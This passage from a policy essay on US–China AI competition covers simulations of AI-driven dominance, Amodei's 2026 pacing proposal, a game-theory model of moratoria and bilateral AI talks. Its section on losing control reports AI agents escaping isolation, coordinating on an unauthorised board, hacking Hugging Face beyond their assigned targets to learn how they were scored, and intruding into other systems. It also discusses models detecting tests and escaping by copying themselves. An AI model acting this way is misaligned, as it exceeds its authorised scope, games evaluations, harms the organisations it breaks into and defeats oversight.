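Nobody has measured *β* or *ρ* for AGI because it doesn't exist yet, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a head start of between three months and two years. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. To do that, the leader's income has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's for all 20 years.

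These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He let the technology gap's own growth rate fall anywhere from −30 to +50 per cent a year, with every value equally likely. That choice alone made AI research self-reinforcing in about five eighths of the runs. The income gap reached 100-fold in 2,024 runs, and research was self-reinforcing in 1,942 of them. Only 82 of the 1,500 or so runs without self-reinforcing research reached that level, or about 5 per cent, so dominance without an intelligence explosion is possible in the model but rare.

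In another 28 per cent of the runs the leader and follower were technically diverging, but after 20 years the leader was on average only 30 per cent richer, which is hardly dominance. In the remaining 21 per cent they were heading back towards equality.

The length of the head start made less difference than one might expect. With fast investment, the gap reached 100-fold in 46 per cent of runs after a three-month head start and in 62 per cent after a two-year one, and it closed in about 20 per cent of runs either way. If this is right, the fact that Chinese models are only months behind is less reassuring than it seems, because whether a lead grows or fades depends more on the strength of the feedback than on the lead's initial size.

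### What would break the loop

The loop stops if the follower copies faster, the leader runs out of new uses for AI, or income no longer buys much more hardware. Slow investment delays the divergence but can't prevent it when chips are plentiful.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. One strategy, "full-stack denial", limits the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure. At medium strength it prevented a 100-fold gap in 68 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 per cent of those with one. "Ecosystem containment", which keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevented the gap in 15 per cent and less than 1 per cent of these cases, respectively. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial prevented the gap in about a quarter of the intelligence-explosion cases if the follower began soon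 enough.

It is hard to see how China could carry out full-stack denial against the United States. It can withhold rare earths, but it doesn't control the supply of the best chips, and a country with a fifth of its rival's income would have less leverage than China has now. Today's export controls work in the opposite direction, with the leader restricting the follower.

The model leaves out war, alliances and the possibility that people lose control of AI. It also assumes that AGI can replace human workers completely and that the strength of each feedback never changes. Sytsma acknowledges that if copying became easier as the gap grew, because there was more to copy, the gap would stop growing at some large but finite size.

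He is inconsistent about whether a lead would be permanent. In his preface, he writes that falling behind becomes "essentially permanent", but in his conclusion he writes that advantages can still be contested and that economic dominance doesn't mean a country can compel others by force. The conclusion fits the model better, because 20 years of simulated growth at fixed rates can't show that a lead would last for a century.

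### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Sytsma treats deployment as following fairly naturally from having better AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), thinks deployment is the main thing that separates rising powers from the rest. His theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use. He argues that a country gains a lasting economic lead by spreading such a technology through its whole economy over decades, and that inventing it first or dominating one new industry matters much less.

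Ding's best-known case covers 1870 to 1914. Germany dominated the new chemical industry, especially synthetic dyes, but the United States overtook Britain as the most productive large economy. He attributes this mainly to machine tools, which American companies used to make standard parts for many products. The United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could adapt the tools to each industry, and this mattered more than having the most brilliant scientists.

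CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a related argument in *National Power After AI*. Industrialisation took decades, and it changed which resources made a country powerful. Railways, for instance, favoured countries with plenty of the raw materials for steel. AI could likewise increase the value of something a country already has but undervalues.

China might already be ahead by Ding's standard. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* argues that economic advantage comes from being first to spread AI through industry, and that China is probably doing this faster. It notes that China installed 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots and that more than 100 million people a day use ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao. But neither figure measures how much AI has raised output. Most industrial robots repeat fixed movements and don't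 use anything like a frontier model, and 100 million people is about 7 per cent of China's population.

The obvious reply to Ding is that superintelligence could spread itself by working as an expert engineer in every factory at once, whereas the United States needed decades to train its engineers. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner forecasts very fast growth on the assumption that AI will take over labour in this way.

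This answers the part of Ding's theory about skills, and it may be enough for work done on a computer. Physical work would still need machines. If a country started with 10,000 capable robots and doubled the number every year, it would reach 10 million in ten years. That growth would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but ten years is much longer than a lead of several months. A follower that started one year later with the same number of robots would have 5 million by then.

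### Outgrowing everyone else

A country that leads in AI might gain lasting power without attacking or threatening anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Davidson (2025) asks whether the country with the best AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage simply by growing faster, without breaking any international norms. One of his two arguments depends on growth continuing to accelerate after AGI.

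A follower could then shrink relative to the leader even if it stayed the same amount of time behind, just as the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability when AI progress speeds up. If the doubling time in the robot example fell from a year to three months for both countries, a follower one year behind would have a sixteenth as many robots as the leader instead of half, at least until growth slowed.

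Davidson deliberately does not address whether other countries would use force to stop one country from getting far ahead. A rival that saw itself shrinking to a sixteenth of the leader's size would certainly consider using force.

### Ahead in different things

It is harder to tell who would get a lasting advantage if neither country leads in everything. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, describes several separate contests for the best models, for computing power, for influence over the technology and standards other countries use, and for putting AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. He thinks that winning one doesn't automatically help a country win the others.

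He accepts that American companies have far more computing power, but thinks Chinese companies could spread cheaper, slightly less advanced AI around the world and lead in applying it to physical things. He calls the likely result an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which each country leads in different parts of AI and neither wins outright. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* similarly puts the United States ahead in software and agents and China ahead in physical AI.

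This arrangement might not be stable. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026), which summarises Stokes's report, says some researchers hope that robots will help AI learn how the physical world works, providing another path to general intelligence. If they are right, a lead in using AI could become a lead in the technology itself.

Sytsma's equations show how the country that starts with the best AI could fail to end up dominant. In his development flywheel, *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, and the gaps in technology and deployment would otherwise each close at a rate of 0.2, so the country with the larger combined lead eventually pulls ahead in both. If the United States leads by 0.3 in technology and China leads by 0.4 in deployment, China has a net lead of 0.1, which grows until China leads in technology too. These numbers are invented, and China's shortage of chips would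 probably limit its deployment long before then.

### Who uses Chinese open-weight models

Some people who want to race think that influence follows from having the best technology. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes a view in which the United States need not think much about how its values relate to its AI strategy, because the technical contest will decide whose values spread. Chinese open-weight models are widely available but behind the best American ones, so their use gives some evidence about whether influence depends on having the best technology.

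Customers often choose weaker models. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China found that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy. They attributed this to low prices, the ease of adapting the models, and performance close to the frontier. They concluded that American companies had no open-weight model that could compete at the same price. The committees found that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can download a model, modify it, rename it and build it into another product.

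According to The Cipher Brief, Alibaba's Qwen models have had more than 700 million downloads worldwide, developers have made over 180,000 models from them, and countries across the developing world are using Chinese open-weight models to build their own AI. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*.

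These figures probably overstate China's share of important work. One developer can download the same model many times, and OpenRouter appeals to people who like to switch between models. A large company may instead buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Even so, most customers in these figures do not pay for American models, although those models are several months ahead. Kahl notes that the best Chinese and American models are already almost equally good at many ordinary tasks, such as summarising documents and writing routine code.

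It is less clear how much power China gains from this. Someone who downloads a model may pay its developer nothing and send back no data, so neither of Sytsma's loops gets much stronger. Selling access helps the developer more, and the Chinese company MiniMax gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from selling access abroad. The committees' chairmen worry more about political influence, since a model's training reflects its developer's priorities and can affect how it presents information. That influence could last, but Beijing can't adjust a copy that is already running on someone else's computers.

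Low prices also matter most when the models are almost equally good. If only the leader's AI could design a cure for a disease, hospitals would not choose the follower's AI because it was cheaper. Open-weight models therefore show that a lead of a few months does not guarantee influence, but they are much weaker evidence of what would happen if only one country had superintelligence.

### Keeping an advantage for good

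A leader that wanted permanent dominance would have to stop every other country from building a comparable system, or stay so far ahead that rival systems could not threaten it. Staying ahead might not be enough, because a less capable AI could still help someone make a biological weapon. The leader would therefore probably need to control who could build advanced AI anywhere.

To keep its lead, the leader could start by restricting China's access to chips, but export controls would not be enough because China also makes its own. The leader would have to persuade China to allow inspectors into its chip factories and data centres, or destroy those it couldn't inspect. It would also have to account for millions of chips that other countries already owned.

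Monitoring AI development would be harder than monitoring nuclear weapons. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud, Stokes points out that chips, data centres, electricity and skilled staff all have civilian uses, so finding them doesn't prove that a secret programme exists. He also warns that AGI might arrive too gradually for anyone to notice when it happens.

Better algorithms would make the inspectors' job harder every year. If the computing power needed for a given level of AI kept falling 2.5-fold a year, as it did between GPT-2 and 2026, a system that took 100,000 chips to train could be trained on about ten a decade later. The trend may well slow before then, but a leader that planned to rule for good could not rely on that. It would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of computers, including those inside its own borders.

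If a rival refused to cooperate, the leader would need to use force or credibly threaten it. Stokes's report covers measures for stopping a rival, from diplomacy and espionage to missile strikes, which he calls the most dangerous. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes him as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". He is discussing how to stop China from getting AGI. A single strike might delay a programme by a few years, but to make the advantage permanent, the leader would have to be ready to strike again whenever China rebuilt. China would have nuclear weapons each time unless the leader had found a way to disarm it.

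Past empires could not make their advantage permanent because they depended on people. Officials took bribes, soldiers refused orders, and new rulers had different aims. AI might remove these weaknesses. Millions of copies could examine satellite images, chip sales and electricity use without getting tired, and an AI could keep the same instructions for centuries. Robots would not rebel, which is why Aschenbrenner thinks a dictator with robot police might rule for good. This potential change is the best reason to think a permanent advantage might now be possible.

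Small changes in reliability would greatly affect the chance that control lasts. A system of control with a 2 per cent chance of failing each year would have about a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would be about 95 per cent. These failure rates are invented, but someone who expects permanent control has to believe that AI could make failure extremely rare, even while rivals use AI to look for weaknesses.

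Sceptics doubt that there is any point at which the leader has won. Asia Society describes AGI as a changing ecosystem that competitors "can and will replicate", and The Cipher Brief says that no single threshold would give a decisive or permanent advantage. AI does improve continuously, but Sytsma's gaps also grow continuously, so the leader could still gain a lasting advantage without crossing a threshold. CSET's point about industrialisation is more troubling for the leader. If a new technology changes which resources make a country powerful, the leader could spend decades guarding chips and then find that a rival had learned to build powerful AI without them. A superintelligence might foresee such a change, but it would have to foresee every one to make the lead permanent.

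The leading country's own politics could also end its dominance. Washington has changed its chip policy several times since January 2025, and permanent control would have to survive every future election. To prevent a reversal, an American government could hand enforcement to an AI that later presidents had no power to overrule. But then nobody could correct the AI's mistakes, and the United States would no longer control the system enforcing its dominance.

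## September to December 2026: slowing down, staying ahead and talking to the rival

Belief in a permanent advantage usually makes people want to go faster. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down, although he still thought a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. To reconcile these views, he proposed that American companies slow down by no more than their existing lead.

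### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second is that in July, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

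By pacing he means giving companies enough time to make each model safe, and giving outsiders enough time to check. Companies would go on training new models. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of ongoing access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
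3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because models were so weak that studying them to prevent later dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

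He thinks competition with China limits how much of that time democracies can take. If American companies slowed by more than their lead, he writes, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. Those projects might lose control of their AI, and if they didn't, China could use it to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" through measures such as export controls. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former AI adviser, similarly argues for building a lead and then using some of it for safety.

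### How much time a lead buys

If the United States used its lead to slow down, it wouldn't gain much time. Suppose it is seven months ahead and halves its rate of progress while China continues at full speed. The American lead shrinks by half a month every month, so the two countries are level after 14 months. By then the United States has made only seven months' worth of progress, a delay of seven months. Slowing more sharply would use up the lead sooner but produce the same total delay.

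A slowdown of Amodei's year or two would therefore last longer than the current lead. Using up the whole lead would also leave the two countries level just as AI was becoming most dangerous.

However, China might not carry on at full speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to save energy. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation closes about half of that gap. Chinese companies also benefit from waiting, because the training data that American companies buy at a premium is often much cheaper a few months later.

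If American companies kept new models to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. But the delay wouldn't slow AI down inside the American companies, where Amodei fears that it is starting to improve itself. Limits on computing power or automated research would slow it down, and ChinaTalk expects that the United States would then lose a chunk of its lead, but probably not all of it.

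These estimates depend on scarce evidence about distillation, and the situation is changing. Anthropic says that hiding its models' reasoning may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If this lasts, the American lead should grow towards 13 months, which would let the United States slow down for longer and stay ahead. But Chinese companies would then depend less on American models, so an American slowdown would do less to slow them. They can still learn from the code that American models write, because customers have to see the code to use it.

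In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the lead in models is the wrong thing to measure. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and he estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. Because research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, this might make the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast. The laboratory could use some of that speed for safety work and still keep up.

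He would pace AI by limiting the computing power that companies use for research, while letting them run as many copies of finished models as they like. Suppose the United States has 9 units of computing power and China has 1, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States would have 8.5 units left to run its models and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Even if its models were no better than China's, the United States could run many AI workers and cyber defenders for each Chinese one.

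Parrack also thinks that pacing might add little delay, because accidents already slow companies down. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. His argument is persuasive as long as the US keeps its advantage in chips and American companies can protect their models from theft. He says they are not on course to provide that protection. His argument also makes pacing in the US depend on denying chips to China, whose cooperation Amodei's third step requires.

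### How large a lead is enough

On a visit to Washington, Qian met several people who wanted stricter export controls so that the United States would have a large enough lead to feel comfortable slowing down. She asked how large that lead would need to be, and nobody had a clear answer. From the policies they supported, she concluded that the answer was always "the larger, the better". If so, they may never consider the lead large enough to slow down.

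Qian thinks the problem is more psychological than technical. Chinese models have stayed months behind on general tests, but people who fear losing the race find other signs that China is winning. For example, they point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, although industry uses nearly two thirds of it and China lacks the chips to turn the rest into computing power. They also expect China's surveillance system to give it better training data, although companies in both countries train largely on the same internet. Only about 1.1 per cent of the internet is in Chinese, and Chinese companies still buy specialised data for the later stages of training.

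Her objection is strong, although Amodei's essay contains the beginnings of an answer. The lead has to be at least as long as the safety work will take, plus a margin for errors in measuring the lead. If the work takes one to two years, a seven-month lead isn't enough, but two and a half years probably is. Nobody knows how long the work will take, though, so anyone who wants to postpone the slowdown can always ask for a longer lead. A government that seriously intended to slow down could prevent this by announcing in advance how long a lead would be enough and how it would measure it.

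Katzke and Futerman's argument implies that the lead that makes Americans feel safe enough to slow down could also provoke an attack. Bauschard cites a 2025 report suggesting that Beijing might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI before the advantage became durable.

### When the winner loses control

A lead is worth having only if the country that holds it controls its own AI. Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of a race: that the rival wins, that the race causes a war, and that humans lose control of AI. The first two are familiar from past arms races. If humans lose control, the AI could gain the dominance that the winning state wanted for itself.

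The risk comes partly from training, in which developers reward a system for doing what they want but don't really know why it does it. Many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training and very different behaviour later. Testing may not reveal which goal a system has, because frontier models can often detect when they are being tested. Whatever its goal, a superintelligence would probably do better with more resources and without people who could switch it off. It might copy itself over the internet or persuade someone to leave it running.

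Rendall and colleagues also mention that a superintelligence trying to escape its owner could send its code to weaker countries and promise to help them dominate the world. The owner would then lose its monopoly on the system, which could keep its advantage from being permanent.

A race makes these problems worse because it leaves less time for safety and encourages governments to want AI that seeks power on their behalf. The likelihood of a loss of control is very uncertain. In the 2023 survey of experts, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, thought it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

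The incidents of 2026 are newer evidence. According to METR's investigation, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, after exchanging messages on an unauthorised board when they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Parrack lists other cases from that summer, in which OpenAI's agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about such activity.

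These incidents show that capable agents sometimes break rules to complete a task, that large numbers of them can do it together, and that their developer may not notice straight away. They don't show that the agents seek lasting power. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. The agents were also taking a hacking test, although they attacked targets they hadn't been given, and OpenAI was able to stop them. A superintelligence that behaved the same way might be impossible to stop, but the incidents are weak evidence about whether developers will solve the problem before they build one.

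### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that everyone would benefit from one but that each country would do better by breaking it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to work out when this is true. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, but readers can check their mathematics without trusting their motives.

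The model has two players, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each chooses once, to race or to pause. If a racing player wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that everyone loses control of the superintelligence, a figure that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If a pausing player wins, there is no such risk. The payoffs are:

- 1 for winning safely
- 1 − *W* for losing safely, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
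- −*C* for both players if they lose control, where *C* can be much larger than 1.

Two more variables determine who wins. *Δ* is the frontrunner's lead in capability and *σ* is the amount of uncertainty. If both players make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*Δ*/*σ*))

If only one player races, its odds of winning are multiplied by e^*B*, where *B* = 0.15 ÷ *σ*. Let *L* be a player's chance of losing when both make the same choice. It should pause if its rival pauses when

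*C* ≥ (*W* ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

and should pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* ÷ 0.15) × (e^*B* − 1) × *L* − 1

Depending on which of these conditions the two players meet, they end up in one of four "worlds":

| World | What happens |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears losing more than it fears a catastrophe |
| Trust | Each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race |
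| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |

In this example, the two countries are equally capable (*L* = 0.5), the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and *σ* is 0.1. *B* is then 1.5, and a country that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The two thresholds for *C* are 1.59 and 8.86. The following table gives one country's expected payoff at three values of *C*.

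| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both countries race and get 0.28 instead of the 0.50 they would get if both paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a moratorium have in mind. When *C* is 5, a country does best by matching its rival. When *C* is 10, it should pause even if its rival races, because the extra chance of a safe win is no longer worth the extra risk.

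A large lead changes the result. If *Δ* is 0.2, the frontrunner has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. Once *C* is above about 1.35, it should pause even if its rival races, since it would still win 62 per cent of the time. This partly supports Amodei and Buchanan, because a country with a big lead can be more careful and still probably win. But the laggard should keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.56, so between those two values only the frontrunner pauses.

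Belief in a permanent advantage affects the model through *W*. If *W* were 0.3, because the loser would soon catch up or share the benefits, two equal countries would be willing to pause together even if *C* were zero. When *W* is 1, *C* measures how much worse a loss of control would be than losing to the rival. An official who shares Bessent's view of a Chinese victory might think the two are almost equally bad, in which case *C* is close to zero for him and he should race.

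The model probably makes pausing look better than it is, because it assumes that a pause removes all the risk. One country still wins even if both pause, so the choice is closer to careful versus careless development than to a real moratorium. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations it affects only who wins. They acknowledge other simplifications: each country chooses only once, elections and domestic rivalries have no effect, and the race ends when one country succeeds, although the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence.

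They also argue that governments increasingly see a loss of control as damaging. They cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and Biden's executive order, though Trump revoked the order in 2025. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump has rejected calls to slow down because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead.

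### Sharing power beforehand

Two countries could also make losing less frightening by agreeing in advance that the winner won't take everything. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse propose agreements to share power, made before anyone knows who will have it. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, such an agreement would lower *W*.

The timing of an agreement to share power is very important, because the leader has less reason to sign as the race becomes easier to predict. Suppose a country values power at the square root of its share, so the first half of the world's power is worth more to it than the second. A guaranteed half is then worth about 0.71, while a gamble on getting everything or nothing is worth the probability of winning. The country should accept an equal split even if it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, but not if it has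 a 90 per cent chance.

The larger problem is that a winner with a decisive advantage could break the agreement, and nobody would be strong enough to stop it. Fearon uses this commitment problem to explain why countries sometimes fight even when a deal would leave both better off. An agreement would be more credible if it gave the other country something it could keep, such as its own computing power and working models, instead of a promise of future generosity. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, perhaps by enforcing an agreement itself, but both countries would then have to trust the AI to do what its designers intended.

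Both a pause and a power-sharing agreement also require verification, which can be less reliable the more each side fears losing control. In the worked example with two equal countries, if *C* is 5, a country should pause when it thinks the chance that its rival will pause too is more than about 20 per cent. If *C* is 2, the chance has to be more than about 79 per cent. Rough inspections might therefore be enough if both governments were badly frightened, but not if they were only a little worried.

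Amodei's embedded evaluators are the most concrete proposal for seeing what happens inside a company. Banks already accept something similar from their regulators. Such an arrangement would be much harder between rival countries, because the evaluators would learn the laboratories' secrets. If inspections proved impossible, each country might fall back on threatening to sabotage the other's project, as under MAIM.

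### How Beijing answered

Chinese officials treated Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said spreading fear and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*. Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a veiled appeal to contain China. China Daily, another state paper, compared the proposed coordination among American companies to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reported.

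They had a point, since Amodei asked China to cooperate eventually while urging Washington to widen the gap in the meantime. Anthropic had argued in an earlier paper that America mainly had to avoid squandering its advantage. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX broadly supported Amodei's essay but didn't comment on the parts about China.

Some people in China are just as afraid of an American monopoly. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that if he slowed his own work, other companies' models would develop anyway, so he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race". He said that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies, as quoted in ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Amodei sees an American lead as breathing room, but the prospect of that lead keeps Liu working. Liu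 is one employee writing on a personal blog, but the post spread widely and readers were mostly sympathetic.

Beijing shares some of this concern. Xi said in July that AI should always remain under human control, and Chinese standards officials have warned that humans could lose control of it. China Daily called for cooperation on risks that neither country could manage alone. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is more worried about foreign AI, and named Anthropic's Claude and an OpenAI hacking model as new threats to China's cybersecurity.

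### From Washington to Shenzhen and Miami

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, 12 days after Amodei published his essay. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The AI agreements were small parts of a broader package that included lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese purchases of American coal.

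Bessent had focused on the incident channel in the preparatory talks. But as the Greek technology publication InfoCom noted, the White House didn't say when the channel would start operating, what would count as an incident, or what each country would have to tell the other.

The channel could still be useful without an agreement on slowing down. OpenAI's agents got into government systems in Australia, and they might equally have got into one in China. Beijing would have had to decide whether an American company had made a mistake or the American government had attacked it. A quick and credible explanation could prevent a dangerous reaction, but Washington can give one only if it knows what happened. OpenAI took until 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, to establish that its agents had probably carried it out. The channel would therefore work much better if companies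 had to report such incidents to their own governments at once.

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks on 19 November included the principle that humans must stay involved in military decisions, but no written statement recorded it. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments published Biden and Xi's agreement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The principle Bessent described is potentially much broader, since most military decisions don't involve nuclear weapons, but it is also vaguer. For example, an officer who approves a list of 500 targets in a minute is involved in the decision, at least formally. Without a written text, neither country can hold the other to a particular meaning, and a future American government might not regard the understanding as binding. The principle also concerns how armies use AI, not how quickly companies develop it.

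The next opportunity to put something in writing is the G20 summit of leaders of the largest economies, in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to attend and that the two would meet there (AiF, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Patrick (2026), citing unnamed sources in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda by July and saw it mainly as a backdrop for a meeting between the two men.
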